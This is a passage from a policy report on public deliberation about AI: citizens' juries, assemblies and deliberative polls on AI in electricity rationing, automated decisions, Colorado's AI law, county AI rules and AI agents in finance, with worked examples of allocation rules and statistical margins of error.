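Early in the planning, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should share out electricity at all. The researchers thought the question was legitimate, but their project was about AI. The method they had borrowed, guidance ethics, also assumes that a technology will enter society and focuses on how to steer it. One juror objected in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary, [or] desirable to use … at all".

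Pop Stefanija and Heyman's main criticism of their own work is that a jury run this way can lend public approval to an aim the organisers had already chosen. No company stood to profit, but the researchers' project depended on the answer to the forbidden question being yes. The restriction also removed the first of the five decisions about AI in a control room, whether to automate, and left jurors with the choice of goals. A utility that controlled a panel's remit could restrict it more drastically.

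By the end of the household exercise, jurors were nonetheless implying that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for AI to settle. Pop Stefanija said in the interview that the results raised the question of whether technology should decide such matters. If its remit had included that question, the jury could have turned this doubt into a recommendation, for instance that AI may forecast a shortage but a published rule must decide who loses power. Instead, the doubt is recorded mainly in the researchers' notes and one questionnaire.

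To their credit, the researchers published the instruction and the complaint, which few sponsors do. Without their article, an outsider would see only a list of principles that a jury had agreed on.

### Seven principles

The jury's final product was a list of seven principles, each linking a value to a requirement for the AI system. The third column below, added for this report, shows what a programmer would still have to find out.

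| Value | What the AI system must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Guarantee everyone's primary needs | Which needs are primary, and how much power they take |
| Solidarity | Redistribute in favour of the disadvantaged | Who is disadvantaged, and how much more they get |
| Safety | Not cut off supply without validating the situation | Who validates it, and how quickly |
| Impartiality | Exclude certain discriminatory data | Which data |
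| Privacy | Limit data collection and processing as far as proper functioning allows | How much accuracy to give up for privacy |
| Transparency | Give access to its algorithms, in common language, for audit | Who may audit them |
| Justice | Allow users to object, and take objections into account | Whether an objection counts during the shortage |

Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembles the abstract principles that expert committees write, which the jury was meant to improve on. They mainly blame the early stage of the technology. The system had no data, no algorithm and no plan for its use, so the researchers had no answers when jurors repeatedly asked what data it would use and how it would decide. Nobody had lived with such a system, so jurors could not draw on experience.

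That explanation is only partly convincing. The organisers had asked for guiding principles, so the panel produced a list of them. The hardest choices, how much power a household needs and who goes without, concern electricity rather than software. A panel can therefore consider them before anyone writes any code.

### A worked example: 70 megawatts for 100

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented unless a source is named. It leaves out shops, hospitals and power line limits, and it assumes that meters can cap how much power each household draws.

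A city has 100,000 households, and each wants 1 kilowatt (kW), so demand is 100 megawatts (MW). Supply is 70 MW. Ten thousand households count as disadvantaged. That is close to the proportion of Europeans, 9.2%, who said they could not keep their homes adequately warm in 2024, a Eurostat figure quoted by EESC (2025), an EU advisory committee. Suppose that 0.5 kW covers primary needs such as a fridge, lights and a boiler's pump. The principles of fairness and solidarity then suggest a rule with three steps:

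1. Give every household 0.5 kW. This takes 50 MW and leaves 20 MW.
2. Raise the disadvantaged households to the full 1 kW. This takes 10,000 × 0.5 kW = 5 MW and leaves 15 MW.
3. Divide the 15 MW equally among the other 90,000 households. Each gets another 0.17 kW, which makes 0.67 kW in all.

An equal split would have given every household 0.70 kW. Giving priority to disadvantaged households therefore reduces each other household's share by only about 33 watts, the power of a few light bulbs. A jury that saw this figure might have found it easy to choose solidarity.

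The third step also requires someone to specify whether households share the remaining power equally or take turns. The dispatch calculation represents the rule as three values of the penalty v: a very high one for unmet primary needs, a lower one for disadvantaged households' other needs, and the lowest for everyone else's other needs. But any division of the last 15 MW gives the same total penalty. The software could bring 30,000 households up to full supply, leave 60,000 at 0.5 kW, and still satisfy fairness and solidarity.

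*Basic needs against priority.* Let b be the basic amount in kilowatts. Basic needs take 100b MW, and the extra power for disadvantaged households takes 10(1 − b) MW. Both fit within the supply only if

*100b + 10(1 − b) ≤ 70*, which means *b ≤ 0.67*.

If b is between 0.67 and 0.70, the city can meet everyone's basic needs but cannot give disadvantaged households all the electricity they want. Above 0.70, it cannot meet everyone's basic needs, and giving one household priority pushes another further below the minimum. This could easily happen on a freezing evening in a city with electric heating. The jury's list has no rule for choosing between the two principles in that case.

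Giving disadvantaged households priority can conflict with privacy, because the operator does not know which households are disadvantaged. The project's legal report, *Legal Requirements for Automated Coordination Mechanisms for the Sharing of Energy* (Dushi, 2025), describes one solution, which uses detailed data on household devices as a proxy for people's needs. Such data can also show when people cook, wash and go out. A register of benefit claimants would be less intrusive but would miss some disadvantaged people. According to a 2025 briefing on the University of Turku's website, even counting energy-poor Finns precisely is exceptionally difficult, partly because the data are incomplete.

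Suppose the register lists 12,000 households, of which 7,000 are disadvantaged and 5,000 are not. It omits the other 3,000 disadvantaged households. The second step now uses 6 MW, and the 88,000 unlisted households share 14 MW.

| Power per household | Disadvantaged, listed | Disadvantaged, not listed | Others, not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.70 kW | 0.70 kW | 0.70 kW |
| Priority with a perfect list | 1.00 kW | None | 0.67 kW |
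| Priority with the register | 1.00 kW | 0.66 kW | 0.66 kW |

The 3,000 missing households get less electricity than they would if people like them had no priority. Finding them requires collecting more data on all 100,000 households. The principle of impartiality makes this even harder, because data on age or illness can identify someone who depends on a breathing machine but can also be used to discriminate.

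The jury's call for human validation could conflict with its aim of protecting basic needs. The jury did not specify who should validate a cut, so suppose that a staff member must check every household that gets less electricity than it wants. At one minute each, 90,000 checks take 1,500 hours, or 30 hours for a team of 50, and the shortage would probably be over by then. The operator has to close a gap of 30 MW within minutes at most. If it waits, automatic protection may disconnect whole districts, including the people the jury wanted to protect.

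The conflict is smaller if "cut off" means complete disconnection, since the rule leaves every household with at least 0.5 kW. One person could then approve using the rule for the whole city, and staff would check individual households only if the system proposed to disconnect them completely. This reading is workable, but it gives residents much less human attention than the principle seems to promise. The jury should have had the chance to accept or reject it.

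### Limits set before the emergency

A panel can decide before a brownout what an operator may and may not do, and reconvene afterwards to judge whether the operator kept to those limits. It cannot meet during the brownout itself, because the shortage may last three hours and even the short Brussels process took six months from the first preparations to the last session.

This suits power shortages well. Grid operators already plan which areas to disconnect first, so someone chooses the values in those plans long before a shortage. The decision is also predictable, because shortages are much alike. A panel could therefore set limits that an engineer can apply without interpretation: no household below 0.5 kW while another has its full supply, no district cut first twice in a row, no use of data on nationality, and a public report within a month.

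A panel is better suited to setting limits than to deciding a complete order of disconnection, because engineers need room to respond to a failed line or a damaged substation. The worked example suggests that the panel would need a few simulated shortages, showing how much power each group of households would get under each rule.

There are good objections to the idea. People who endorse solidarity in a meeting room may think differently when their own flat is cold. A later panel may disagree ten years on, when more homes have electric heating. A real emergency may also be one that nobody simulated, and a strict rule could then do more harm than an experienced operator's judgement. But an operator with full discretion could call every awkward case exceptional.

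A reasonable compromise is to let the operator break a limit if it records the reason at the time and explains it to a panel afterwards. A new panel would review the limits every few years. The regulator would have to write the limits into the operator's licence, because a panel's report is not binding by itself.

The approach is weaker when the emergency is a failure of the AI itself, such as software that suddenly misreads demand. Nobody can list every such failure in advance, and diagnosing one takes specialists. A panel can still decide who may switch the system off, and whether that person needs permission from a manager who will have to explain the cost.

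### How early is too early?

Pop Stefanija and Heyman recognise the advantage of holding the jury before anyone had built the system, since companies often consult the public only to repair a product that has already caused harm. In Brussels nobody had signed a contract, so the jury could still give any answer. The Korean panel came later and had more facts, but by then refusing would have been expensive.

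Because the jury met early, nobody was waiting for its recommendations. According to Dushi, the project's computer scientists would consider them when designing the system, but whoever installed it could choose its goal. Dushi suggests that Sibelga, the Brussels network operator, might aim only for a stable grid. By January 2025, seven months after the jury, the project had analysed only ordinary days in its two neighbourhoods and no crises. The project ended two months later. Pop Stefanija had said that it would be important to take the results to AI designers and policymakers if the work continued.

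She and Heyman think that a more mature technology would let a jury give more concrete advice. But a simulation may be enough, and the jury would not have to wait until the operator has bought the system. The jury could first decide whether AI should have any part in sharing out power and what it must never do. Some of the same people could return after a trial to set the numbers, when they could see how often the software misjudged a household's needs. The European Commission has shown that a panel can be recalled. *When Citizens’ Recommendations Influence European Policies*, published by the organiser, Missions Publiques, reports that the Commission's energy efficiency panel of 150 people made 13 recommendations in 2024, and that members met again in February 2026 to hear what had been done with the recommendations.

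### Finland's assembly on household energy

In January and February 2025, a citizens' assembly in Finland considered how the state may steer households' energy use. It discussed grants, prices and advice rather than AI, so any conclusions about AI are inferences. But one part of its subject, demand response, was close to the Brussels question. Demand response means shifting electricity use to times when power is plentiful, for example by heating water at night, and it increasingly relies on automatic controls.

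Researchers at the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute organised the assembly. Representatives of the environment and economy ministries sat on the steering group that set the assembly's task. According to slides from the University of Turku (2025), the group chose topics on which officials were already drafting policy, including a medium-term climate plan, a national energy strategy and the spending of an EU social climate fund.

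The organisers' final report, *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025), describes the process. Of 8,000 randomly selected people, 186 volunteered and 54 took part. They met on six days, two of them online, and at least 52 were still there at the end. The organisers paid for travel and hotels, and gave €200 to members who attended every meeting and completed the surveys. That requirement may partly explain why attendance held up better than in Brussels, where more than half of the selected jurors were missing by the last session. People with degrees were over-represented, as they often are on such panels.

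Members heard experts on demand response, home heating, energy poverty and energy advice. Their answers improved significantly on four of ten factual statements, though the organisers had no control group. Members then voted on their draft recommendations one by one, kept 22 and approved the whole statement unanimously. No official, expert or researcher wrote or edited the recommendations.

The statement, the Citizens’ Assembly on Energy's *Kannanotto* (2025), is much more specific than the Brussels list. Members asked for:

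- electricity contracts that do not leave consumers with all the risk of sharp price swings
- simple, automated controls that anyone can use
- compatibility standards, so that a household's equipment does not tie it to one software supplier
- grants for small jobs such as extra insulation, as well as for new heating systems
- checks on whether energy subsidies reach the people who need them.

The compatibility standard is the most relevant to AI. It makes withdrawal easier, because a household that can change its software can also stop using it. Members could be this precise because the technology already existed, they were familiar with heating bills, and officials had drafted measures for them to amend.

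The Finnish remit had the same fault as the Brussels one. Members were asked which means of steering households were acceptable, which took for granted that the state should steer them. They pushed back by making the development of energy storage their first recommendation on demand response, so that prices would vary less and households would have less need to shift their use. A panel can question existing policies even when its remit is built around them, provided that facilitators let it.

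The organisers of the Finnish panel also used AI to help run it. They had ChatGPT condense members' questions to the experts, and noticed that it dropped critical ones, including one about whether Finland had to be in the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. At the second meeting, members chose their own questions, and the experts said afterwards that they had been put on the spot. The organisers used ChatGPT again at the third, and members complained that its questions were too general. Members rated the usefulness of the questions at 7.9, 5.6 and 4.4 out of 10 over the three meetings. The ratings do not prove that the software was to blame, since the topics also changed and members liked its questions best when they were still learning the basics. But the lost questions are a warning that software can remove awkward questions without the organisers intending it, whereas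 the Brussels researchers had to instruct facilitators to discourage one.

On 3 March 2025 members presented the statement to senior officials from both ministries. Juhani Damski of the environment ministry called it "a valuable contribution to the preparation of decisions", according to *Thoughtful feedback from citizen's perspective* (2025). Unlike anyone in Brussels, the officials could take each recommendation to a colleague already working on that policy.

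However, officials can accept recommendations politely and say they are ready to use them, then not do so. Jäske and colleagues planned to track the recommendations through 2025. In 2026 the environment minister, Sari Multala, presented the medium-term climate plan to the Finnish Parliament. Tracing the assembly's influence on the plan would be difficult, because some of the members' advice was to continue what the ministries were already doing, such as giving grants for replacing oil and gas heating. If those grants continue, the assembly may have helped to protect them, or the ministries may have intended to keep them anyway.

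## Automated decisions about people: British juries, a US poll and a county assembly

The Brussels jurors doubted that a machine could weigh one household's needs against another's. Software already helps make such judgements about individuals when it analyses medical scans, sorts job applications or suggests what an emergency operator should ask a caller. British citizens' juries considered decisions of this kind in 2019, as did a US deliberative poll in 2025 and a citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, in 2026. Only the assembly touched on critical infrastructure, through the county's emergency telephone line.

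### Accuracy or an explanation: Britain, 2019

In February 2019 two citizens' juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether AI should have to explain its decisions when doing so makes them less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester paid for the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes and the jurors' reasons.

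The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. They picked 36 who roughly matched England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' views on full automation to those in a national survey, much as the South Korean committee had set quotas for opinions on the reactors. But almost all the jurors had seen the advertisement while looking for paid or voluntary work, so the selection was looser than a lottery among invited residents. An independent panel of three people checked the scenarios, witness briefs and questionnaires for bias, which nobody independent had done for the British nuclear consultation of 2007.

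The jurors compared three imaginary systems in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and predicting whether an offender would reoffend. System A was an expert system, which follows rules that people have written. System B was a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees. System C used deep learning, in which a large network finds patterns in data on its own.

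| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Below a human expert | Equal to a human expert | Above a human expert |
| Explanation | Full | Which factors matter, but not how | None |
| Votes: stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Votes: kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Votes: recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Votes: criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation. Thirteen said it was at least fairly important for kidney patients to receive an explanation, but only three voted against System C, so at least ten gave up an explanation they valued for a better match. On criminal justice, no system won a majority, though 28 of the 36 jurors chose one that gave at least a partial explanation.

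The recruitment total combines two different results. Manchester's jurors divided equally, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B. Both juries had the same materials, presentations and facilitators. If the city made no difference, a gap this wide in support for System B would occur by chance less than 2% of the time in a single scenario, and about 7% of the time in at least one of four. The split could therefore be due to chance, or to the discussions, because one persuasive juror can sway a group of 18. An official who had commissioned only the Coventry jury would have seen a clear public preference for System B that Manchester's jurors did not share.

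### When an explanation is useful

Jurors tended to want an explanation when the person affected could act on it. A rejected applicant could write a better application next time, and an offender could learn what to change. An explanation mattered less for patients matched with a kidney, who mostly needed the transplant. A group in Coventry compared the match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

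That comparison leaves out the patients who did not get the kidney, who have more reason to want an explanation. One Coventry juror raised a related problem. Only people who are well enough receive a transplant, so the data provide little evidence of how sicker patients would have done, and the system might go on favouring healthier patients.

Jurors also considered whether there was a right answer for the system to find. In recruitment, they thought there was no single best person for a job. In criminal justice, they saw the data as subjective and possibly biased, and some doubted that software could predict reoffending at all. Jurors expected an explanation to help people spot and challenge bias. Other jurors argued that AI might correct the prejudices of individual officers.

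These jurors were not asked about electricity, but their reasons suggest that different AI tools in a control room need different treatment. A forecast of tomorrow's demand resembles a stroke diagnosis, because it turns out right or wrong and a household gains little from knowing how the software reached it. Choosing which district loses power is closer to the criminal justice case. No choice is "accurate" until someone has decided how bad it would be to cut off each district, and the people without power have good reason to ask why they were chosen. An operator who cited the kidney vote to justify unexplained power cuts would be misusing it.

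The design may have exaggerated the difference between medicine and the other settings. In the health scenarios the jurors heard from people close to the patients' side, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the others they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to offer clear choices, not to match real systems. A simple model sometimes does as well as a complex one, so choosing it loses no accuracy.

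Surveys can mislead if they leave out the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. In a survey cited by van der Veer and colleagues, Diprose and colleagues found that 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but did not ask them to accept lower accuracy in return. The 2022 study *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* had people read definitions and then set a slider between accuracy and explanation for five uses of AI. As its title indicates, they put accuracy first. A regulator that wanted only the general order of priorities could have used this kind of questionnaire, which is much cheaper than a jury. The juries also gave their reasons, which a regulator needs when a new use of AI fits none of the scenarios.

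The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, later wrote guidance for organisations on explaining AI decisions. They advised organisations to be transparent and accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the effects on individuals and society. Van der Veer and colleagues state that the juries informed this guidance, and the advice on context fits the votes well. However, sensible guidance would probably have mentioned context anyway, and Office staff co-wrote the article.

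The juries' votes are now out of date. In 2019 it was reasonable to present a choice between an accurate system that explained nothing and a less accurate one that explained everything. A language model can now write a fluent explanation of almost any decision, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. A jury today would have to consider whether a plausible but unreliable explanation is better than none. The jurors' reasons remain more relevant than their votes, because a rejected applicant still needs accurate information to act on.

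### Colorado's AI Act, 2025 to 2026

In May 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in the United States. It covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the Act's proposals, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use predictive systems, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

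Unlike the Texas utilities' polls of the 1990s, this one had control groups, of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and by 5 in the control group, deliberation accounts for 7 of the 12 points.

A control group is also a sample, and it adds its own random error. For a comparison of the two groups' final answers, the worst-case margin of error is

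*1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/m)*

where *n* is the number of participants and *m* the size of the control group. This gives 9.1 percentage points for the national groups and 18.1 for the Colorado groups. Researchers can do better by comparing changes, because they question the same people twice. If a person's two answers have a correlation of ρ, the margin is multiplied by √(2(1 − ρ)). With an assumed correlation of 0.7, it falls to 7.0 points nationally and 14.0 in Colorado. An effect of 10 points would then be convincing for the country as a whole but not for Coloradans, whose law it was.

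The Act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Government Technology). The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, also said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which will apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

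The new law drops several of the main duties on companies, which no longer have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems, run risk management programmes or assess the systems' impact every year. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, called the programmes and yearly assessments two of the old law's most burdensome requirements. Companies must still keep records and disclose their use of automated tools that materially influence important decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

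The loss of the yearly assessments is serious for people facing these decisions. An applicant can learn from a notice that software took part in a decision, but not if the software rejects people like her twice as often as others. That pattern shows up only across many cases, and the new law no longer requires companies to look for it.

The poll does not seem to have affected Colorado's decision to replace its AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the replacement to fears of over-regulation, which led legislators to set up a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the changes. Federal pressure on state AI laws added to those fears. In December 2025 the Stanford lab helped to host a symposium on public attitudes to AI, where two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte, spoke. The Hoover Institution, another of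 the hosts, published an account that mentions neither the poll nor Colorado.

A lack of public support for regulation was probably not the law's problem. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults, who read briefings and arguments for and against proposals on regulating AI but did not discuss them. One proposal was supported by 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. The participants came from online panels that anyone could join, so these figures are rougher than those from a random sample. The replacement law also had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Legislators of both parties can agree to fewer rules on AI even when voters of both parties want them, especially when companies lobby against particular duties and hardly any voters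 follow the details.

### Snohomish County's assembly, 2026

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to have a citizens' assembly draft rules for the county's own use of AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a non-profit programme, ran the assembly. Its director, Jillian Youngblood, credited the idea to an investigation by local public broadcasters into city officials' use of ChatGPT, according to Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026). But the broadcasters published in late August, after the vote, so the investigation probably gave momentum to an existing plan.

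Five foundations paid for the assembly, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, so the county did not fund the body that was to write its rules. Civic Genius belongs to the National Civic League, which promotes assemblies and has an interest in their success. According to the League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, an outside organisation, FIDE North America, was to advise on the design of the process and also evaluate it, which meant judging its own advice.

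Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and took about 250 more invitations to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Software then selected a representative group of 40 from those who replied. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 helped write the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* therefore overstates the number when it describes 40 residents deliberating over three weekends. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours, and the organisers provided childcare.

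Members heard from academics, a former prime minister of Norway, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and the head of Civic Marketplace, a government procurement company. The company later supported Barrett and Greene's article, which praises the assembly. There is little sign that the company influenced the members, whose recommendations would mostly make AI harder to sell to the county.

No county employee spoke. A councillor, Nate Nehring, had suggested sending staff from the IT department, but the county executive kept them away "to protect the independence of the process", according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). This was too cautious. Staff can answer factual questions in public, on the members' terms, without controlling the panel. The British nuclear consultation went wrong because officials had final say over the drafts, not because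 anyone could question them.

The members saw a list of the AI tools that the county already used, including cameras that read number plates. One member asked "Why are we here" if the county was already using AI. The tool closest to critical infrastructure was Cora, which helps 911 emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Human operators still answer the calls, but members worried that AI would replace them.

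On the second weekend the facilitators had members act out scenes. In one, a person reporting a heart attack struggled with an AI operator that did not recognise the danger. Like the dystopian stories in Brussels, this helps people imagine harm. But the county does not have such a system, and the organisers appear not to have staged a matching scene in which a tired human operator forgets the vital question and the software supplies it.

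Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist who joined because she was against AI, complained that facilitators cut off discussion of the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood said they had to keep to the remit and to what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators, after some argument, attached to the report as an appendix. This was better than in Brussels, where the jurors' doubts never reached the final list. The county also had more control over data centres than the remit implied. That same June, the council paused their development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*).

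### What the members recommended

Members voted anonymously, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Thirty-five of more than 50 did so. The main ones would require the county to:

- use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem
- leave final decisions to people
- tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose AI's part in replies to their emails
- have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal
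- audit AI systems, and do so more often for riskier ones
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
- create a human oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79% of the vote, just short of the 80% threshold. If all 29 members voted, it received 23 votes and needed 24. This was the item with the most direct effect on the county's budget and staff. The only unanimous recommendation was that AI must be the best solution. Any manager who wants to buy a system can claim that it is, so the rule changes little unless the oversight board checks the claim. A high threshold protects a panel from narrow and unstable results, but it also favors general wording.

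The members had a harder argument over when to withdraw a system. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others wanted a limit closer to 5%. The members were right to look for a number that an official could apply, but an overall error rate is a poor one for emergencies. Suppose 3 in every 100 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and a tool misses all of those but handles every other call correctly. Its error rate is 3%, so it would pass under either limit. A panel would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of mistake, starting with the ones that kill people.

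The council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations, and HeraldNet expected it to state which it would adopt, which it would not, and why. The members were due to present their report on 8 July 2026. The council recognised their work that month, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026). Jared Mead, a councillor who co-sponsored the assembly, had told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that filing the report away would be a disappointment. New America's notice of a public discussion on 2 November, with Mead and Nehring among the speakers, describes the assembly's votes but mentions no decision by the council. The promised list of reasons is a better test of the council's response than recognition, which is easy to give.

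### Approving or refusing a system

An official deciding whether to buy a tool like Cora for an emergency line might have the supplier's test results and want to know what residents would accept.

A British-style citizens' jury could compare the tool with a less accurate one that explains its suggestions. Even if organisers chose the 36 jurors at random, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so a vote of 33 to 3 would be informative but one of 20 to 16 would not. The jurors' reasons would be more useful than the vote count. For example, if they accepted an unexplained suggestion during a call but wanted an explanation afterwards for a bereaved family, the official could ask the supplier to record each suggestion and the information behind it.

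A deliberative poll could estimate, for example, how many informed residents would accept each of two limits on missed cardiac arrests. But even the national sample in the Colorado poll, which was nearly seven times the size of the final Snohomish assembly, would give a margin of error of about 7 points, so an official could not treat 55% approval as proof of majority support.

The official can take contract conditions from the Snohomish assembly, such as audits and a human decision-maker. The assembly's rules apply to every AI system the county buys, so officials would not need a new panel for each purchase. The rules do not cover whether this tool is good enough, which the oversight board would judge if the council creates one.

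None of these panels could vote to refuse a particular system. The British jurors chose among three automated systems, so a juror who wanted a police officer to decide could not vote for that. Some of the 15 votes for System A in the criminal justice scenario may have come from these jurors, since one group favoured it for allowing more contact with officers. The organisers counted those votes as support for explanation. If they had offered a fourth option, a human decision without AI, the result could have been different, and an official deciding whether to buy a system at all would have learned more.

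## AI in finance: what companies and regulators have asked the public

Researchers, non-profit groups and public bodies convened the panels on automated decisions in Britain and the United States. AI companies have begun to convene panels too. In November 2025, one of their panels considered whether software should handle people's money. Payments are part of critical infrastructure, so this panel was more relevant to this report than most.

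### The Industry-Wide Forum

The Industry-Wide Forum was a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or transferring money. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later.

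Participants met by video in small groups moderated by Stanford's software platform. It keeps a queue of speakers, prompts people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is rude and moves the group from one proposal to the next. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes dozens of deliberations that the platform's developers hosted between 2018 and 2025. Democracy Technologies, reporting on an earlier event, thought the platform might need improvement but could make such meetings very cheap.

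The platform also helps each group write its questions for the experts. This step is worth checking, because ChatGPT dropped critical questions when the Finnish organisers used it to condense members' questions. Comparing the questions people asked in their groups with those the experts heard would reveal any similar loss.

Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before it becomes final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives percentages, and Meta's refers readers to the lab's full report.

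The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group that advised the forum, surveyed more than a thousand people around the world. The group's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes settings such as handling money, even if that makes it slower. Hardly any of them had let AI manage their money, so most were judging something they had never tried. The group also used the survey to inform the forum, so the similar results are not independent findings.

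### What approval would and would not protect

An agent that needs the user's approval might propose a payment and wait for a tap on the screen, or it might do nothing until the user gives an instruction. Another deliberative poll that November, on Meta's AI glasses, suggests that people care about the difference. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that after deliberating, 85.5% of the 319 American participants wanted the glasses to capture only what the user told them to, while only 46.0% supported glasses that chose what to capture and interrupted to ask permission. These preferences may not carry over to finance, since interruptions probably annoy people more on a walk than during a transfer. But a company could offer an agent that proposes payments and asks for permission, and cite the public's wish for control in support of it.

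Someone also has to decide when the agent should ask the user for approval. If it asks about every bus fare, people will soon approve payments without reading the requests. If it asks only about payments above $100, a faulty agent could make ten payments of $99 before anyone noticed. A useful rule would need to limit the total as well as each payment.

Approval may also change who pays for a mistake. If an agent recommends a $400 payment to a fraudulent shop and the customer approves it, the company can argue that the customer made the decision, even though the customer relied on the agent to check the shop. About three-quarters of respondents in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important. Neither summary of the forum mentions refunds, which would cost companies far more than a confirmation button.

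The Stanford lab announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies. The forum's results do not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### What a control group adds

Meta had been running forums with Stanford for several years by then. Its 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports both groups' answers, so readers can see how much the findings change when the control group is taken into account.

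The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, which people join by choice. About a third, 5,476, were interested in the event. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in the control group, so both groups consisted of people willing to attend. A control group drawn from everyone interviewed would have made it impossible to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of being the kind of person who volunteers.

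One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. Americans rated it from 0 to 10. Participants' average fell from 5.11 to 4.15, but the control group's also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' gives the forum's estimated effect:

*(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59*

Nearly two-fifths of the fall among participants would probably have happened without the forum. The news may have affected both groups, or people may have thought harder about the question the second time.

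American participants' ratings changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals in the tables, but only four of those changes differed significantly from the control group's. Some of the other 12 may still be real effects, because comparing two groups adds random error, which can hide small effects. The smaller shifts in the Texas utilities' polls are also doubtful because those polls had no control group, but the fall in first-choice support for renewables in Corpus Christi is too large to dismiss for that reason.

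Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven at a 5% threshold, so the forum clearly changed some opinions, though nobody can be sure which of the 30 results are due to chance.

A control group is useful only if it resembles the participants, and who chooses to attend can make the two groups differ. In 2023, 74% of the control group completed their short survey, but only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part. Before deliberation, the two groups in Germany differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, when chance would explain about two. In the United States they differed on one. Comparing changes in ratings instead of final ratings removes a constant gap between the groups, but it does not help if the people who attend are also quicker to change their minds.

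Changes in the control group can also create an apparent effect. The largest estimated effect in Germany was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on national organisations for information. Participants' support rose by 0.48 points while the control group's fell by 0.53, so more than half of the estimated effect of 1.01 came from people who had not attended.

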